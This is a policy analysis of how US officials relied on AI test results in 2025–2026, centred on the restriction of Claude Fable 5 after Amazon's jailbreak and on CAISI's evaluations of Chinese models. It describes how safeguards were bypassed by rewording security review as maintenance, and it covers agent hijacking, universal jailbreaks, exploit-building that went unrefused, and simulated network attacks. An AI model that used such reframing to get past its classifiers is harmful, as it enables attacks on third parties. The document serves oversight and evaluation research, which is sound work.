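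GPT-5.6 went to around 20 companies on 26 June. OpenAI had expected that it might need to stagger the release, but not that the government would approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The company shared customers' names and the government gave feedback, Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*. OpenAI said this process should not become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, including people who defend networks. The company agreed to the government's request because it considered this the quickest way to a wide release.

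CAISI then carried out further tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July the company announced that it would release the model to the public two days later, and it did. Altman said afterwards that OpenAI had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration, and called the government's technical abilities impressive. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) does not list the changes. Without such a list, outsiders can't tell whether CAISI's tests led to any of them.

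### What "voluntary" meant

Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that the government had given OpenAI a "green light". A White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

Legally, the official had a good case. The order required nothing of OpenAI, and the company said it had limited the release at the government's request. OpenAI also benefited from cooperating. The wide release came 13 days after the limited one, close to the "couple of weeks" Altman had predicted to his staff.

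However, OpenAI was under pressure to agree. The commerce secretary reportedly wanted the government to approve the model, and officials were clearing its customers. OpenAI had also just seen the Commerce Department issue an order that led Anthropic to take its best models offline. A company in that position can refuse a request, but it has good reason to think that refusing would harm it more than a two-week delay.

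Critics see this as a de facto licensing system. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules had existed since Mythos. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called it a "backdoor licensing regime" built from existing legal powers. In one respect it was worse for developers than ordinary licensing, which normally comes with published criteria and a way to appeal, because OpenAI had neither.

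Ropes & Gray had warned in its analysis of the order that voluntary frameworks tend to become expected standards once enough companies join, but with GPT-5.6 the expectation came before the framework.

Of the four degrees of reliance, this case is closest to the one in which a result triggers a procedure. Officials looked at what the model could do, and a restricted release and more tests followed, although no rule required either. It is less clear whether a test result also ended the restrictions. The public account of that decision comes largely from one unnamed source, who mentioned both testing and meetings.

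### CAISI's comparison of DeepSeek and American models

CAISI does not need the developer's cooperation to report on Chinese models. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run and test them. The AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models and publish the results, and the first major report came out on 30 September 2025.

CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). It used 19 benchmarks, 13 of them measuring performance. Some were public, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and other federal agencies.

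NIST found that DeepSeek's models did worse than American models in almost every comparison, including resistance to jailbreaks and to hijacking (planting malicious instructions for an agent to follow). It also reported that one American model did similar work for 35% less than DeepSeek's best. Even so, downloads of DeepSeek's models had grown by nearly 1,000% since January 2025.

MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags*, written for people who work with government technology, misstated some of these figures. It said that DeepSeek's models cost 35% more, but if the American model costs 35% less, DeepSeek's costs about 54% more. It also presented the gap of over 20% in tasks solved as general, although CAISI had found it in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the difference was largest.

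Politicians used the report to support measures they already favoured. Representative Darin LaHood hoped it would win more bipartisan support for the proposed No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). Lutnick's claim that "American AI dominates" went further than CAISI did. CAISI described its findings as preliminary and said its measurements had known "methodological limitations". It added that by including a model it was not claiming that the model was superior "on any specific task or in general".

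### What the critics said

Eric Hartford, who develops AI models with few restrictions, made the angriest case against the report. Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, called it a political hit piece. He had several specific complaints:

- CAISI used private benchmarks that nobody else could check.
- It compared DeepSeek with too few other open models, such as Meta's Llama or Mistral's, and with no early American ones.
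- It tested for Chinese government narratives but not for American bias.
- It blurred the difference between using DeepSeek's app, which sends data to China, and running a downloaded model, which need not send data anywhere.

The complaint about comparisons is partly wrong, because one of the four American models, OpenAI's gpt-oss, is open. But one open model is too few for a good comparison. If open models generally have weaker safeguards than commercial ones, as Hartford argues, comparing DeepSeek mostly with commercial American models would make it look unusually bad for reasons that have little to do with China. A fairer test would have included several open models with similar budgets.

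His complaint about bias concerns CAISI's instructions more than its methods. The Action Plan had asked CAISI to look for malign foreign influence, and it did. The report's figure for this is also hard to interpret because NIST's summary gives only a ratio. Four times as many misleading answers could mean 4% instead of 1%, or 80% instead of 20%.

Hartford's point about downloaded models matters for privacy, but it doesn't undermine the security results, because an agent that follows instructions hidden in an email puts its user at risk wherever the model runs. NIST also didn't claim in its release that DeepSeek's weights contained a backdoor, the accusation Hartford spent most of his essay rebutting.

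### Later reports on Chinese models

CAISI's next reports gave more detail, and some of their findings favoured the Chinese developers. In December 2025, CAISI rated Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release, though behind the leading American ones. This time it also gave rates for political content. The model agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when questioned in Chinese, compared with 7% in English. A government office planning to use the model only in English would have drawn a different conclusion from one that needed it in both languages.

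DeepSeek V4 Pro led to a more technical dispute. In May 2026, CAISI (2026) estimated that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier, but on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, it looked only about two months behind. CAISI had committed to its own benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked them after seeing where V4 did badly.

To combine the scores, CAISI used an approach based on item response theory, which comes from exam scoring. Each model has an ability, θ, like a student's, and each task has a difficulty, δ, like an exam question's. The chance that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the models' successes and failures. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 200 points triples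 the odds of solving a given task, so GPT-5.5's odds were more than ten times DeepSeek V4's.

Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, traced most of that gap to three of the nine benchmarks used for V4 and had doubts about each. CAISI had run V4 on only part of the first, a cyber benchmark, and estimated the rest. The second, a software test called PortBench, was private. CAISI scored the third, a test of abstract reasoning, differently from the public leaderboard. These three tests made up about half of V4's score because CAISI weighted its five subject areas equally, and the cyber and reasoning benchmarks were the only ones in their areas.

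The other six benchmarks were too easy to reveal much of a gap, though. DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.5 both scored at least 96% on all three mathematics tests, for example.

Brand and Lambert preferred an index by the research group Epoch AI, on which the gap between open and closed models had stayed at three to seven months. They also thought both measures understated what models can do with better software around them, and they disagreed with each other about the true gap. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* reports that DeepSeek itself conceded a lag of three to six months. CAISI's estimate of eight months was at the high end, but all of these estimates put DeepSeek behind.

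The same report found that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American equivalent, on five of seven benchmarks, a finding that a report written to attack DeepSeek would probably have left out.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) was similarly mixed. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on this Chinese model, and it refused most openly malicious requests about cyberattacks. But it never refused when CAISI gave it the practical work of building exploits. CAISI also warned that users can strip such safeguards from an open model.

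In July 2026 UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American institutes, jointly tested Kimi K3, the newest model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) rated it well below the best American models. On average it reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated network attack, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. But it finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, which only Claude Mythos Preview had managed three months earlier. Its true success rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. The institutes concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone gave it a way in.

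They published this warning on 23 July, four days before Moonshot was due to release the model's weights. After the release, nobody could have limited the model to 20 approved companies, as the US government had done with GPT-5.6, so the warning was mainly useful to network defenders.

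## Why did the US government restrict Claude Fable 5, and was the evidence good enough?

In June 2026, an order from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off its two newest AI models three days after releasing them. Officials acted on a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around the safeguards of one of the models, Claude Fable 5. The case for an emergency order depended largely on whether this gave attackers anything they couldn't already get from other models, and there is little public evidence that it did.

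### From release to shutdown and back

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer protections and was available only to vetted partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, for finding and fixing software flaws. Fable 5 was available to everyone, with classifiers that screen for dangerous hacking requests and pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Before the release, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was far better than Opus 4.8 at skills such as developing exploits, while Fable 5, with its classifiers on, performed about as well as Opus 4.8. A jailbreak of Fable 5 could therefore unlock at most the difference between its performance and that of Mythos 5.

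Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found that Fable 5 would refuse to review software for security flaws but would help if researchers presented the job as ordinary maintenance. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. They sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak but also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of all companies' frontier models.

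The next day, officials told Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A source close to the company said officials gave it 90 minutes. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 pm, requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. US export rules count access by a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the letter also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it took both models offline for everyone that night.

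Officials seem to have wanted the models taken offline. A US official told Axios that when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick to point out that the models would have to go offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026).

The Commerce Department never published the directive. Its contents are known from Anthropic and from reporters who obtained copies or descriptions of it, so it is hard to say exactly what finding the government relied on. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground" because it used powers that Congress had not designed for publicly accessible AI systems.

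Talks stalled in the first week. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). More than 100 US companies and federal agencies regained access. The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the following day.

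Lutnick attached conditions to lifting the controls. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for present and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls. None of these conditions sets a level of safety that a test could measure, so Anthropic could not know in advance what result would bring the controls back.

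### What officials said and what Anthropic said

Officials complained about both the jailbreak and Anthropic's response to it. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls*, a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, wrote that Amodei had refused to fix it. Another official told Axios (*They screwed us*, 2026) that Anthropic had known a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway. Administration officials also accused the company of failing to "honor" Executive Order 14409, although that order's testing scheme was voluntary.

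People close to Anthropic denied that it had refused to fix anything. They said that in its first call, the government gave no details and only demanded that the company take the model down. Anthropic also said that the government had explicitly approved the release. The company agreed with its critics that it had known a jailbreak was possible, and it had stated at launch that probably no one could make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

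In the most serious allegation, officials said that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model, according to Fox Business. If that were true, the order would be fairly easy to defend. But officials have released no evidence for it, and the one outside expert known to have read Amazon's report described something much smaller.

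That expert was Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security. According to her account, summarised in *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026), the researchers gave Fable 5 code with known vulnerabilities and it produced patches. They then manually turned its output into scripts for testing those patches. An attacker could use the same process to find flaws, but Moussouris thought it was also the most valuable thing a model could do for defenders, and that any attempt to block it would make the model worse for them. Anthropic had asked her to review the report, so she was not a neutral reader.

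Anthropic was even less neutral. Its best products were off the market, and it had filed to list its shares. Its fullest account, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), makes three main claims:

- Less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 had. Fable 5 had also written code that showed how to exploit one of them, and all eight other models that Anthropic tested could do this too.
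- A new classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases.
- CAISI had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the order, doesn't mention the exploit code. It mentions only that the technique had identified "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities". The omission matters because Anthropic later published a list of what Fable 5's classifiers should and shouldn't block. The list classes fixing known flaws as benign, but developing exploits as a high-risk use that the classifiers should stop. By the company's own standard, the safeguards probably did let through something they were meant to catch, even if a much weaker model could also write it.

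The 99% figure also covers only the technique in Amazon's report, not other wordings that might achieve the same thing. If 1% of attempts still got through, and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says the rare leaks aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. The new classifier also flagged more of ordinary users' harmless coding requests.

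### Was it really about China?

Some reports suggest that officials had another reason to act. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one person familiar with the matter who said the government suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had never raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak.

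A related dispute is better documented. Some weeks before the order, the administration objected that a foreign telecommunications company with access to Mythos had ties to China. Anthropic says it quickly cut the company off. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that this episode damaged trust, and that the NSA was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. White House officials told Axios that the administration had threatened Anthropic with controls at that time.

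Suspected links between China and a company on Mythos 5's partner list would help explain why the order covered that model as well. Amazon's researchers had bypassed the filters on Fable 5, but Mythos 5 went to vetted partners without the same filters. The suspected links bear much more directly than the bypass on whether those partners could be trusted. Officials may also have included Mythos 5 because it was the same underlying model.

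On the first day, an administration official also told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the model had to stay locked down until the government's national security apparatus was "hardened", perhaps within a few weeks. That is a reason to delay any model with strong hacking skills, whatever Amazon had found. So the public record contains several explanations for the order, and the jailbreak report supports only some of them.

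### What Amazon's report could show

Amazon's researchers showed convincingly that Claude Fable 5's safeguards could be bypassed, and Anthropic did not dispute that their technique worked. But a successful bypass doesn't show how often a safeguard fails, how many kinds of harmful request get through, or how much an attacker gains.

Officials should not have been surprised that a jailbreak of Fable 5 existed. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that Anthropic's model card disclosed one. UK AISI had developed it for single exchanges within hours, then extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Anthropic maintained that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, which opens up a wide range of harmful tasks, so UK AISI's jailbreak was presumably narrower. But in April UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 in six hours,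 and the US government did not order OpenAI to withdraw that model.

There was an argument for treating Fable 5 differently. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, according to an administration official, other models on the market did not exceed the capability level that Mythos had reached. On this view, a small flaw in a very capable model's safeguards can matter more than a large flaw in a weaker model's. This is reasonable, but it requires evidence that the flaw gave access to the extra capability.

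*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two ways a government could decide whether to restrict a model. It can ask whether the model materially adds to what an adversary can already do, or it can restrict any model that has a sensitive capability, whatever else is available. The first approach keeps controls rare. The second is easier to administer, and there is a serious argument for it. No government can take a capability back once it has spread, so waiting for proof may mean acting too late. Anthropic's defence works only under the first approach. Hoefer objects that officials chose between the two approaches implicitly, in an unpublished letter.

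Even under the first approach, Anthropic's comparison is inconclusive. Amazon's researchers had used code with known vulnerabilities, which weaker models turned out to find too. A test made of problems that every model can solve can't show whether the strongest one would do better on harder problems. A more useful experiment, which nobody has published, would have tested whether Fable 5, with the researchers' technique, could break targets that Mythos 5 could break and Opus 4.8 couldn't. The officials would have been right if Fable 5 broke them, and otherwise the jailbreak would have added nothing.

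The limited evidence suggests that the added danger was small. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to reverse its decision, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). They conceded that Mythos-class models were very good at finding and exploiting flaws, but argued that other models could do the kind of code review that Amazon had found. Many signatories use such models for defence, so they also had an interest in the outcome, but their claim was easy to check. Anthropic later stopped blocking this kind of work. It reported that its next model, Opus 5, had the same safeguards as Fable 5 except that all users could look for vulnerabilities in source code. Allowing this was safer with Opus 5 because it was well behind Mythos 5 at exploiting the vulnerabilities it found.

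### Who checked before the order

About a day passed between Jassy's call to Bessent and Lutnick's letter. In the weeks before the launch, the US government, UK AISI and private testers had helped Anthropic attack the safeguards for thousands of hours in total. CAISI also seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The government therefore had far more evidence about Fable 5 than Amazon's report.

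It is much less clear whether anyone in government used that day to compare Fable 5 with other models on Amazon's examples. A US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests once it was apparent that the issue needed attention, but did not say whether this was before or after the letter. Anthropic says it had received only verbal evidence from the government when the letter arrived. By that night, the company had found that other public models could discover the same flaws. A rough comparison was therefore possible within a day, though a careful one on harder targets would have taken longer.

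That evidence was enough to demand an urgent explanation and ask for a fix, but it was weak grounds for shutting down a product in use worldwide, unless officials had other information that they haven't disclosed. The strongest defence of the order is that a pause of under three weeks was reversible, unlike a wave of cyberattacks. But cyber defenders also lost Fable 5 during the pause, and rival models with jailbreaks of their own stayed available.

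### Did CAISI's tests matter?

Transformer argues that CAISI was "only peripherally involved" in the decision. In its account, the order resulted from a contest for influence among people close to the president, including Sacks, Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and several business leaders. CAISI's head, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on the model's abilities, but Politico did not list him among the officials who weighed in on the first response. Bessent and Wiles then pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access. Transformer also notes that the published safety documents for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI.

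In Axios' account of the following weeks, CAISI played a larger part. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to show that it had dealt with the problem. CAISI and the NSA judged its changes inadequate, which led to further fixes, and agency heads then approved the result one by one. This account comes from a single US official, who had an obvious reason to present the process as technical. But Anthropic, which had been on the opposite side from the government, also says that CAISI tested both versions of the safeguards.

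The accounts are consistent if CAISI had little say in imposing the controls and more in the terms for lifting them. Its testers could tell Anthropic that a fix wasn't good enough, and Anthropic had to listen because it wanted its models back. But the testers could not decide when the dispute would end, which also depended on the agency heads and how well the company got on with them.

It is odd that CAISI rejected the first round of improvements to the safeguards if, as Anthropic says, it found even the old ones extraordinarily strong. Both could be true if the old safeguards were strong overall but had one weakness worth fixing. CAISI could clear this up, but Transformer reports that in June the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments of models. That ban was either partial or short, because CAISI and UK AISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July.

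Of the four degrees of reliance, the order comes closest to a result triggering a procedure. Officials acted within a day of hearing about Amazon's finding and left the model's future undecided while Anthropic worked on a fix. The order also partly resembles citing a result for a decision that had other grounds, because the NSA reportedly wanted controls before Amazon's finding existed. The decision to lift the controls depended more on tests, but no threshold settled it. Nobody has said publicly what CAISI and the NSA required, so it's impossible to tell whether the final version passed a test or officials decided that enough had changed.

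### A scale for jailbreaks

Both sides used the word "jailbreak", which can describe anything from a trivial problem to a catastrophic one. When Anthropic redeployed Fable 5, it proposed a way to rate how serious a jailbreak is, and it published a detailed draft soon afterwards. The draft scores each jailbreak on four criteria and adds up the scores to assign a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is several times more serious than the one below. The last column of this table applies the criteria to Amazon's finding.

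| Criterion | What it measures | Likely score for Amazon's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Zero on Anthropic's account; the maximum if it opened up Mythos 5's full abilities |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack it works on | Low: several flaws, but one kind of task |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Medium: a simple request, followed by manual work |
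| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can find the technique | High: a plain rewording, which soon became public |

The scoring stops if the capability gain is zero. Amazon's finding would therefore score CJS-0 on Anthropic's evidence, however easy it was to use, but could score near the top on the officials' claims. Using the scale would have narrowed the argument to the size of the capability gain, which testers can measure, but would not have ended it.

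Who did the scoring would also have mattered. Anthropic drafted a scale on which its own case scores zero, and in June only Anthropic had published a comparison with other models. CNAS suggested a better arrangement, in which CAISI and the NSA reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on models from across the industry and rate its severity. CNAS's four criteria include how dangerous the unlocked material is compared with what is already available, and whether the technique still works in long agent tasks, which Anthropic's draft does not score separately. Hoefer doubts that the agencies have the technical capacity for such comparisons. The Fable 5 case is weak evidence either way, because officials left themselves so little time.

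The baseline in Anthropic's draft rises as other tools improve. Its example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell in December 2021, before any other tool could, would score high, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. A moving baseline makes sense for deciding whether to restrict one model. But if all models get better at hacking at the same time, each new jailbreak can score zero while the overall danger grows, so someone has to track the overall danger separately.

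The draft does let reviewers raise a score, though never lower it, and one of the listed reasons for raising it is that a jailbreak has no quick fix. Moussouris thought this one had no real fix, so officials could have argued for a higher rating under Anthropic's own rules.

In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published its own version, the Jailbreak Rating Framework, which scores four similar criteria from zero to three. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* reports that capability gain again limits the overall rating, and that the forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

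A rating of one jailbreak still can't show whether a company's safeguards are worse than its competitors', because testers have to attack several models in the same way to compare them. The research group FAR.AI did this with four frontier models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. It found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks against the two weakest, covering cyber as well as chemical, biological and nuclear threats, and none against the two strongest. With results like these in June, officials could have seen whether Fable 5 was unusually easy to break before singling it out.

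## Is policymakers' reliance on evaluation results growing?

Policymakers probably rely on evaluation results more than they did in November 2024, when Paskov and colleagues said evaluations were gaining influence. More laws require testing, CAISI tests models from more companies, and in June 2026 US officials restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI partly because of testers' findings. But the US government dropped a binding reporting duty in 2025, and there is no good count of how often officials cite test results.

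Reliance grows if test results inform more policy decisions, or if they carry more weight in those they already inform. Decisions are the most direct measure, but few leave a public record, and that record depends on what journalists cover. Laws, institutions and official documents are easier to count. They show that officials have a duty, the means or an inclination to use results, but a government could test more without using them.

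### Laws that require testing

| Jurisdiction | November 2024 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China | Security assessments for public AI services | The same, now with a national standard |
| EU | AI Act adopted, but its testing duty not yet in force | Testing duty in force and enforceable |
| US federal government | Developers of the most powerful models had to report safety test results | No duty; voluntary testing |
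| California | None | Large developers must follow their own published frameworks |
| New York | None | Similar to California, from January 2027 |
| Illinois | None | Similar to California, from January 2027, with annual audits from 2028 |

Two of these six jurisdictions had a duty in force in November 2024. Three do now, and five will in January 2027. Audit requirements are new, since none of the six had one in 2024.

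The US federal government went the other way. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, required developers of the most powerful models to report the results of their safety tests to the Commerce Department. President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025. Federal officials lost a legal right to see those results and have since depended on what developers agree to share. This is the strongest evidence against growing reliance, because most of the leading developers are American.

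*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of the problems with benchmarks, reported that regulators increasingly used them and gave three examples: the EU's AI Act, Biden's order and the AI Diffusion Framework, a US export rule. Trump had already revoked the order, as the review noted, and in May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the export rule, leaving only the AI Act.

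The repeal did less damage in practice than on paper. The government's testing institute survived under a new name, and the Congressional Research Service notes that some tasks in Trump's June 2026 order resemble those in Biden's. It also sees a shift in purpose from AI safety towards security threats such as cyberattacks. The federal government returned to testing after about 16 months, but with a narrower focus and no obligation on developers.

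The state laws could also weaken. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual collection of data on AI, the president issued an executive order in December 2025 that required the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and tied some federal funding to states' willingness to avoid conflicting laws. Texas legislators had already removed most of the private sector's obligations from their AI bill before they passed it in 2025. The Texas law isn't about testing frontier models, but it shows that a strict proposal can end up as a mild law.

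### Testing bodies and their budgets

CAISI now has agreements with five developers, up from two in November 2024. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, the five include every major American frontier lab. CAISI gave a total for its evaluations but no yearly figures, so it's unclear whether the pace of testing has risen.

It is clearer that officials have found more uses for tests. In March 2026, CAISI agreed to help the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the federal government's purchasing, test AI models before agencies use them. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* reports that the two bodies also planned guidelines and checklists for other agencies.

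The GSA drafted a contract clause that would let the government test suppliers' AI systems for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content". If the GSA adopts it, test results could affect which suppliers keep federal contracts. This use of results would be far more routine than restricting a frontier model, and probably less visible. The agency did not answer FedScoop's questions about its current methods or whether it would publish the assessments.

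Two other projects followed. In July, CAISI's parent agency launched the AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that grades models in selected areas on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). In October, the data company Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark it built with CAISI (renamed CAISSI in the autumn) to help agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry (FedScoop, 2026, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*).

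Governments are also cooperating more on evaluation methods. CAISI founded an international network of government bodies in November 2024, and its members have since agreed on a list of good practices for automated tests, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*.

Estimates of CAISI's budget differ widely. Transformer puts it at about $15 million for 2026, made up of $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year, $10 million government loan. *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire* (Cummings, 2026), a company blog post, gives $55 million from the 2026 spending bill and calls this the largest allocation in the centre's history, but that figure may cover all of NIST's work on AI. Transformer's estimate is more credible because it breaks the sum down by source, though the loan portion is not a lasting increase.

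According to Transformer's figures, UK AISI has a little under $90 million in funding, almost six times as much as CAISI, and more than three times as many staff. If Cummings were right, UK AISI would have only about 1.6 times as much money as CAISI.

CAISI also had a difficult 2026. In April, the White House removed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job. In May, the Commerce Department deleted without explanation a section of its website about the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *Careers at CAISI*, updated on 30 September, lists six teams, none of them hiring.

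CAISI has no permanent legal basis. A House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would give it one, but a procedural rule limited the bill's funding to $20 million. Another draft would authorise $100 million, but Transformer reported in the summer that it had almost no chance of passing in this Congress. More people in government want test results than in 2024, but CAISI, which produces them in Washington, is still small and easy to overrule.

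### Citations in official documents

Nobody seems to have published a count of how often bills, official reports or hearings cite evaluation results. The closest data cover AI in general. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2025* found 1,889 mentions of AI in the legislative proceedings of 75 countries in 2024, up 21.3% from 1,557 the year before. The 2026 edition found that US states passed 150 AI-related laws in 2025, up from fewer than 10 in 2020, and that US agencies issued 58 AI-related regulations.

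As mentions of AI increase, mentions of evaluations could rise without evaluations becoming any more important. If 5% of mentions of AI in legislatures had referred to a test result in both 2023 and 2024, the number of these references would have risen from about 78 to about 94. A more useful measure would therefore be the share of AI documents that cite a test result.

Such a count would be fairly easy to start. Stanford HAI finds state AI laws by searching for the phrase "artificial intelligence" in their final text, and researchers could search the same laws for "red-teaming", "benchmark" or "evaluation". They would then have to read each passage, because requiring a test is different from drawing a conclusion from its results. Databases that trace references from policy documents to research would help less, because their coverage is uneven and they miss results that officials mention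 without a reference.

Even a rising share could have causes other than growing reliance. Companies supplied 13% of the witnesses at congressional AI hearings in 2017 and 2018, and 37% in the Congress that began in 2025. Their staff know the test results and have reasons to quote the good ones, so more company witnesses could mean more citations. The hearings haven't grown steadily, and the number of witnesses fell from 131 in 2023 to 102 in 2025.

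Evaluators also design tests to attract officials' attention. Wei says that RAND's team asks whether demonstrating a capability would "activate policymaker attention and action". This can mean testing a less worrying ability because it relates to something officials already care about or have powers over. The approach is sensible for researchers who want to be useful, but it means that some results are cited because researchers chose tests that officials were likely to notice.

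Scholars describe growing reliance on evaluations. Esposito and Zhang write in *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) that companies' benchmark scores are "cited in regulatory filings". Abdu and Jacobs argue in a Yale law journal essay that the adoption of evaluations as a governance tool is shifting power in AI policymaking. These scholars may well be right, but without a count of such cases it's impossible to say how fast reliance is growing.

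### What policy staff do with scores

The best-known study of how people use benchmark scores is *More than Marketing?* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024). In September 2024, the researchers interviewed 19 people in the United States who worked in research, product development and policy, and asked whether benchmarks influenced their decisions.

People in research, product development and policy all used scores to compare models with one another. In research, a better score than the previous model's was often enough to call a new model good. People in product development and policy usually wanted more evidence before making an important decision. One policy researcher said that informing policy required understanding models' "absolute capabilities". An official who knows that one model scores 80 and another 70 still doesn't know whether either is dangerous. Another policy researcher highly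 valued using the models directly, because new kinds of model make old benchmarks useless.

Poor scores also influenced decisions more than good ones. A bad result could stop a model's development or release, but a good one did not guarantee that the model would go ahead. One research engineer called a very poor score a "hammer blow".

The study is weak evidence about policymakers. Only three of the 19 interviewees worked in policy, two as research scientists and one as a senior manager, and at least one of the scientists built benchmarks as well as using their results. The team found participants through personal contacts, recommendations and social media, and few of them had decided against using benchmarks. The interviews took place two months before Paskov and colleagues' paper. They describe roughly where things stood in 2024, and can't show growth unless someone repeats them.

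Tests have since become somewhat more like what the policy researcher wanted. UK AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview could complete a simulated attack on a corporate network. This is evidence of what the model can do, regardless of how other models score, and is easier to act on than a ranking.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) reports on a newer set of interviews, held between February and April 2026. The paper gives the number of interviewees as 12 in one place and ten in another. Five of those listed hold policy roles: three run or lead evaluations at government agencies, one is a policy assistant in Europe and one is head of policy at a nonprofit. All five raised or discussed the problem that a single headline score hides details that a claim depends on, such as which subtasks the model did well on.

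This suggests that some policy staff read results critically. But the team recruited interviewees through its own networks and held the interviews to design a reporting tool, so the interviews don't measure how much officials rely on evaluation results. Two interviewees' jobs are still informative, because they run tests at a government agency to inform policymakers and the public.

### Decisions that results changed

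The table lists the best-documented cases since November 2024 in which officials had a test result in front of them.

| Date | Result | What officials did | Part the result played |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | CAISI found DeepSeek's models less secure than American ones | Politicians used it to support restrictions they already favoured | Cited afterwards |
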